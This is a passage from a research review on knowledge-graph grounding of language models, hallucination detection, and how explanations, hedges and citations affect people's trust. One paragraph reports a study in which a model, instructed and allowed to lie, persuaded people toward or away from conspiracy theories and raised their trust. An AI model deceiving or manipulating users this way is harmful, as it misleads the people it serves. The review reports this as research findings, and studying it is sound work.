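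A biomedical benchmark gives more favourable results. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) asked five models 150 questions. Fifty questions required one link in a graph, 70 required several, and 30 required broader reasoning across graphs. Each model answered once from memory and once by writing a query, which a program then ran on the graphs. The table shows the share of exactly right answers, first from memory and then with the graphs.

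| Model | One link | Several links | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% → 95% | 80% → 88% | 78% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88% → 90% | 68% → 72% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3 | 85% → 88% | 55% → 55% | 52% → 50% |
| Qwen | 83% → 86% | 54% → 54% | 50% → 48% |
| BioGPT | 78% → 80% | 40% → 45% | 38% → 42% |

Across all 150 questions, the graphs added about six points for GPT-5.1 and less than one for Llama 3 and Qwen. GPT-5.1 also wrote the best queries, so a stronger model may gain more from a graph when the task is to look things up. When a query was invalid, the system returned nothing, even if the model could have answered from memory. A system that used the model's own answer in those cases might have done better.

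The design favours the graphs, because Sarabadani and colleagues produced the correct answers by running their own queries on the same graphs. A perfect query would therefore score 100% even if the graph were wrong, and a true answer from memory would count as an error if it were missing from the graph. The test measures how well a model retrieves what a graph contains, which is useful to someone who already trusts the graph.

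Sarabadani and colleagues also conclude that the graphs greatly reduced hallucination, but they give hallucination rates only for answers the models gave from memory, ranging from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They define a hallucination as an answer with any claim that isn't in the graph, so an answer copied from a query result can hardly count as one. One of the five graphs also isn't curated in the usual sense, because two of the researchers had helped build it with language models.

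The sample is also small. Each reasoning question is worth more than three percentage points, so the two-point losses for Llama 3 and Qwen amount to less than one question. Some figures may be averages over several runs, because they don't correspond to a whole number of questions. For example, 95% of 50 is 47.5.

### How much of a gain comes from the graph

A system that uses a graph often has other new parts, which may account for much of the improvement. Salnikov and colleagues, who used Wikidata to choose among a model's candidate answers, measured the graph's contribution by training a ranking program with and without the graph.

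With T5-Large, an older model, the first candidate answer was right 24.0% of the time. A ranking program that read only the questions and candidates raised this to 36.6%, and adding a description of the paths in Wikidata raised it to 39.0%. The graph contributed about 2.4 of the 15 points gained. For the stronger Mistral model, ranking without the graph raised accuracy from 46.6% to 50.9%. Ranking with the graph gave between 49.6% and 51.5%, depending on how the program worded and marked up the description.

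Salnikov and colleagues also had two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Mistral, rank the candidates without task-specific training. Both ranked candidates from four different models. In all eight comparisons, adding text from the graph made the ranking worse, by half a point to five points. Without the graph, Qwen2.5-7B reached 41.4% on T5-Large's candidates, better than any method that used the graph.

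The graph helped when the researchers had trained a program to use it, but the additional text distracted general models. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because the test supplied the correct Wikidata entity for everything named in a question. Real systems have to identify those entities themselves and sometimes choose the wrong ones.

### Where grounding fails

An answer based on a graph can go wrong at four steps. The graph may lack the fact, the system may retrieve the wrong fact, the model may not use the retrieved fact, or it may draw the wrong conclusion. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A model that could answer 75% of the questions correctly from memory would then do worse if it relied entirely on the graph.

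In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) ran experiments that separate some of these failures. They gave small models stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. The models could first extract triples from the story, such as who was whose sister. A graph neural network trained on similar stories then used the triples to suggest an answer. Nobody checked these triples, so the experiments are better evidence about using a graph than about curated knowledge.

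| What the model received | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Story and correct triples | 8.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Story and triples it extracted | 6.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Story and a hint based on extracted triples | 12.6% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Story and the correct answer | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

A missing fact can break a chain of reasoning. On average, the extracted triples included about 71% of the facts in a story. If a question depended on four facts, each with a 71% chance of being included, all four would be present only about a quarter of the time. The graph neural network answered 60.7% of the questions correctly with the true triples but only 24.9% with the extracted ones. Its hints still raised the accuracy of all three models by between a quarter and two thirds of the original figure, so an incomplete graph can help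 a weak model.

**Retrieving the wrong fact** becomes more likely as the search widens. When Yasunaga and colleagues collected paths of up to three links from ConceptNet, they retrieved an average of more than 400 nodes per question, including irrelevant ones such as "holiday" and "river bank". An earlier system that didn't score nodes for relevance gained about three points over RoBERTa when the question and answer option mentioned ten concepts or fewer, but almost nothing when they mentioned more. Yasunaga and colleagues' system, which does score nodes for relevance, gained 3.5 points when they mentioned more than ten.

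A query can also run without error and return the wrong result. In the biomedical benchmark, 87% of Llama 3's queries were valid, but only 72% gave the same result as the correct query. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 96% and 91%. Shortest paths can mislead too. Salnikov and colleagues found that the shortest path in Wikidata between the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin and China ran through Japan, and a reader would learn little about either from that path.

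Even with the right triples, a program can introduce errors when it turns them into sentences. Salnikov and colleagues' system had triples stating that Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles and acted in *Titanic*, but one of their programs turned these into a sentence in which he played Jack Sparrow. Another described Louisa May Alcott and the fictional Ramona Quimby as men, although the triples listed both as female. A fixed template avoids such inventions, though its sentences are less natural.

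**Ignoring the evidence** is easiest to see when the evidence states the answer. Kelesis and colleagues told the models the correct relationship, but Llama 3.2 3B still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Larger models would almost certainly do better, but designers can't assume that a model will repeat a fact just because it was given one.

**Poor reasoning from correct evidence** explains much of the remaining error in the same experiment. The correct triples added less than five points to any model's accuracy, even though the graph neural network answered most of the questions from those triples alone. The small models had sufficient facts but couldn't combine them. Adding facts can also lower accuracy. Gemma 3 4B fell from 13.5% to 1.6% when it received its own extracted triples, and it did worse with a hint and those triples than with the hint alone. Llama 3.2 3B did about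 equally well with the hint whether or not it received the triples.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Adding entries to the graph can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't help a model that can't use the facts it already has, and it gives the search more irrelevant entries to sort through.

### Detecting hallucinations that survive retrieval

*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model hallucinates after a system has retrieved triples for it. People checked answers from three graph-based systems on three sets of factual questions. About 30% of the answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the known facts or the retrieved triples, or was supported by neither. The systems used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The study has no matching figure for the model without a graph, so it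 shows that many hallucinations remain after retrieval, but not how many retrieval prevents.

In one case, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples available to it showed that PLS Inc sponsored MarketMakers and that MarketMakers was a business conference. The model instead answered "Dealmakers Expo", another event the company sponsored, guessing from its name that it was a business event.

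Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, looks for signs of this in how the model handled the triples. It measures the model's attention to each node and link as the model wrote its answer, meaning the weights the model gives to earlier words when it chooses the next one. LUCID also compares the wording of each relation with the question. It attaches these numbers to the retrieved part of the graph, and a graph neural network estimates the probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The researchers trained this network on answers that people had labelled.

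LUCID's AUROC, the chance that it rates a hallucinated answer as riskier than a sound one, ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across the nine combinations of systems and question sets. Its AUROC was higher than those of 15 other methods in six of the nine, often by a small margin. It classified about 73% of answers correctly on average, but a detector that approved everything would be right about 70% of the time if 30% of answers contained hallucinations.

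Ranking answers by risk is still useful for deciding which ones to recheck. Zhu and colleagues kept the answers that LUCID rated as safe and sent the other questions to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. With one system and question set, the small model got 69.2% right and the large one 77.0%. The combination got 76.3% right and cost $11, compared with $31 for the large model alone. Judging by the cost, the large model handled roughly 35% of the questions. Sending it a random 35% would have raised accuracy to only about 72%, so LUCID was identifying many of the answers that needed correcting.

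LUCID needs a model's attention weights, so outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep those weights private. It also doesn't check the triples against another source. If Wikidata gave a wrong birthday and the model copied it, LUCID would probably rate the answer as safe.

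## What fabricated facts and cited sources do to people's trust

Some hallucinations get past graphs, filters and detectors, so readers are the last check on a model's answers. They may believe a fabrication and act on it, or they may notice a few fabrications and stop trusting the model's true answers too. Reducing one of these harms can worsen the other. For example, a warning that makes readers suspicious of everything will lead them to reject more false answers but also more true ones. An experiment that tests whether people rely on a model appropriately therefore has to show them both right and wrong answers and count how often they accept each.

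### Believing answers that are wrong

Many people say they trust AI answers. TechRound reports on a survey by Which?, a British consumer organisation, in which 51% of UK adults said they used AI to search for information online. Nearly half of these users trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. But when Which? tested several AI tools, ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, which is false for British residents because they don't need a visa. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said passengers can always get a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight.

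In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant read 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

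The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey. When readers misjudged the models' accuracy on the exam questions, they mostly overestimated it.

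In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some responses gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

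The questions were harder than usual for these models, which got only 50% to 63% right, so the same readers would be less overconfident about a more accurate model. Most participants also knew little about the exam subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

A model can also raise trust while it misleads. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative and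 reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. Lying on instruction is different from hallucinating, but the result is a good reason not to treat a rise in reported trust as an improvement.

### Whether satisfaction tracks correctness

Krause and Stolzenburg (2024) argue in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* that language models can give people good explanations for commonsense questions without any explicit store of knowledge. They asked volunteers 20 questions from ten commonsense tests and received usable responses from 81 people, mostly students. Participants answered each question themselves, then saw GPT-3.5's answer and explanation and rated the explanation. Of the ratings, 66% were "good" or "excellent", and 86% were at least "fair".

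Krause and Stolzenburg don't report separate ratings for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from the questionnaire whether people preferred the correct explanations. GPT-3.5 got about 74% of questions right across the ten tests. If it did equally well on the 20 in the questionnaire, about five explanations supported a wrong answer or no answer, and those five would have received a quarter of the ratings. Only 14% of all ratings were below "fair", so even if every low rating went to those five, people would have rated them "fair" or better more than 40% of the time.

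The ratings did correlate with how easy participants found the questions to understand (0.64). Participants often gave low ratings to one explanation, in which GPT-3.5 declined to choose on the grounds that it had too little information. Those ratings may have been a fair response to an unhelpful reply, but they also suggest that people can dislike abstention even when they know nothing about a model's record.

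A larger experiment does treat right and wrong answers separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote a justification for every answer, right or wrong, and participants saw it in half the cases.

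Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, the average ratings were high and nearly the same for right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also raised people's acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78% and of wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the questions were deliberately misleading. Kim and colleagues drew the questions from surprising facts in two children's books and kept those that fewer than half of a test group could answer. One was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The result may not apply to a rule such as "gunshot victims rarely grin", which readers can compare with their own experience.

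People often accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contained a visible contradiction. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

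### Model-written explanations and retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with the Wikipedia passages behind them as aids to fact-checking. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw its explanation together with the passages.

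Passages and explanations seemed equally useful on average. Readers got 73% of the claims right with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% without help, and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the results differed greatly depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
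|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, readers who saw its explanation did worse than readers who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them would have done slightly better than the people who read the explanations.

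Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. Readers given both took as long as readers given only the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong, those given both got 43% right, compared with 54% for those with passages alone. With 16 people in each group, differences of this size are uncertain.

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same Wikipedia passages, so the experiment doesn't purely compare generated knowledge with retrieved knowledge. Without the passages, ChatGPT's verdicts were right only 59.5% of the time. Retrieval made the model more accurate, but readers who saw only its summary couldn't look for evidence against it in the passages.

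With a more accurate model, explanations would become better than passages on average. If the model were right 95% of the time and readers behaved as they did here, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Readers with explanations would still catch only about a third of the model's errors.

### Rejecting answers that are right

Si and colleagues also found that arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when its verdict was right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim, such as one that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, when he ranked fifth.

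People may also reject a true answer because it comes without support. In the experiment with Theta, 28 participants wrote that they went against answers that had no explanation, and 29 wrote the same about answers with no sources. Kim and colleagues had added and removed this support without regard to accuracy, so in this experiment its absence was not a sign that an answer was wrong.

Inconsistency over time can cause the same loss of trust. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. One participant said, "I don't trust it as much," explaining that ChatGPT didn't answer simple questions consistently.

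Chatbots still have this problem to some extent. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

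A person who asks a chatbot a question only once, on a day when the answer is wrong, can't notice that its answers are inconsistent. If they ask again, they may notice and doubt both answers. Full Fact's test measured only the chatbots, so it can't show how often either happens. Full Fact has also reported isolated but serious errors, such as the chatbot Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

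The evidence for this second harm is weaker than for the first. Si, Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues measured how people judged individual answers, not whether people who had caught a model in a fabrication later rejected its true answers. A direct test would reveal an error to only one of two groups, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

### What hedges do to readers

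Hedging is supposed to prevent both harms by making people doubt the answers that deserve it. In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to hedges. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

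| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not applicable |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine points, mainly because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those without the AI, almost all of whom searched the internet.

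The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was right, and the benefit probably came from making people more cautious in general. In the group with first-person hedges, people did their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and their accuracy was about the same on both. Caution made sense with an AI that was wrong half the time, but with a reliable one, misplaced hedges would lead people to reject more correct answers.

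People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the AI, although they rated its trustworthiness about the same as people who saw none. A company that judged its product by how much people wanted to use it might therefore remove hedges that made its users more accurate.

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on its opening words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the range is far too wide to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge that chat models produced. If a model used it for answers that were right 60% of the time, readers like these would reject most of the right ones.

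In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with about 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers also included several sentences of detail and links, which may have reduced the hedge's influence. A developer who wants wording to match a model's confidence, as faithful uncertainty requires, would have to test the wording in the kind of answer people will read.

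Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence that hedges help when they match the model's internal confidence. Their second experiment included explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. In a reanalysis, they kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. However, no participant used a system that consistently hedged in the right places.

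### Whether showing a source helps

Some of Theta's answers also included links to three web pages. Kim and colleagues obtained the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
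| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas explanations led them to accept more of both. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. The best choice depends on the model's accuracy. With Theta, which was right half the time, sources alone gave slightly better results than sources and explanations together. If acceptance rates stayed the same, a system that was right 90% of the time would do better with the two together, leaving people with 74% correct answers instead of the 69% they would have with sources alone.

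Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still got only 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

People overstate how much they check sources. In the medical experiment, participants said they had relied on the linked sources for roughly two thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right.

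A citation can raise people's trust in an answer even if few of them open it and it doesn't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each person saw replies with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links relevant to the reply, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

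People trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted replies with random citations less than replies with relevant ones, so the quality of the citations made some difference. Ding and colleagues state that even random citations raised trust, but the direct comparison in their main text covers only random citations that people checked. People trusted those replies (7.55) no more than replies without citations (7.73).

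People checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 replies, just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so even fewer can have read the page. This suggests that an irrelevant source can go unnoticed nine times out of ten. People who checked also trusted the replies less, perhaps because doubt had made them look. Nobody scored whether the chatbot's replies were true, so the experiment measures how much people trusted them, not whether that trust was justified.

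### Facts from a graph as support

None of these experiments showed people paths from a knowledge graph or compared an everyday rule from a graph with one written by a model. Any claim that graph-backed premises lead to more appropriate reliance is therefore still an inference.

A triple has an advantage over a link because readers can see the whole claim without opening anything, and most people don't click. But a path of triples beneath an answer also works as an explanation, and explanations made people accept wrong answers more readily. Readers couldn't tell if a model had ignored the triples it displayed. To check an entity fact, they would still have to follow its reference.

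Readers can judge a commonsense rule equally well whether it comes from ConceptNet or from a model. Naming the graph might make a rule seem more authoritative without adding evidence, as random citations may do. To test this, researchers could give people the same right and wrong answers to everyday questions, supported by a rule from a graph, a rule from a model, or no rule. Another group would see the model's rules falsely labeled as coming from a graph. If that group accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the same rules without the label, the label would be causing misplaced trust.

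Such a test should include rules that are true but don't support the conclusion, like "mothers help their children" in the example of the woman and the girl.
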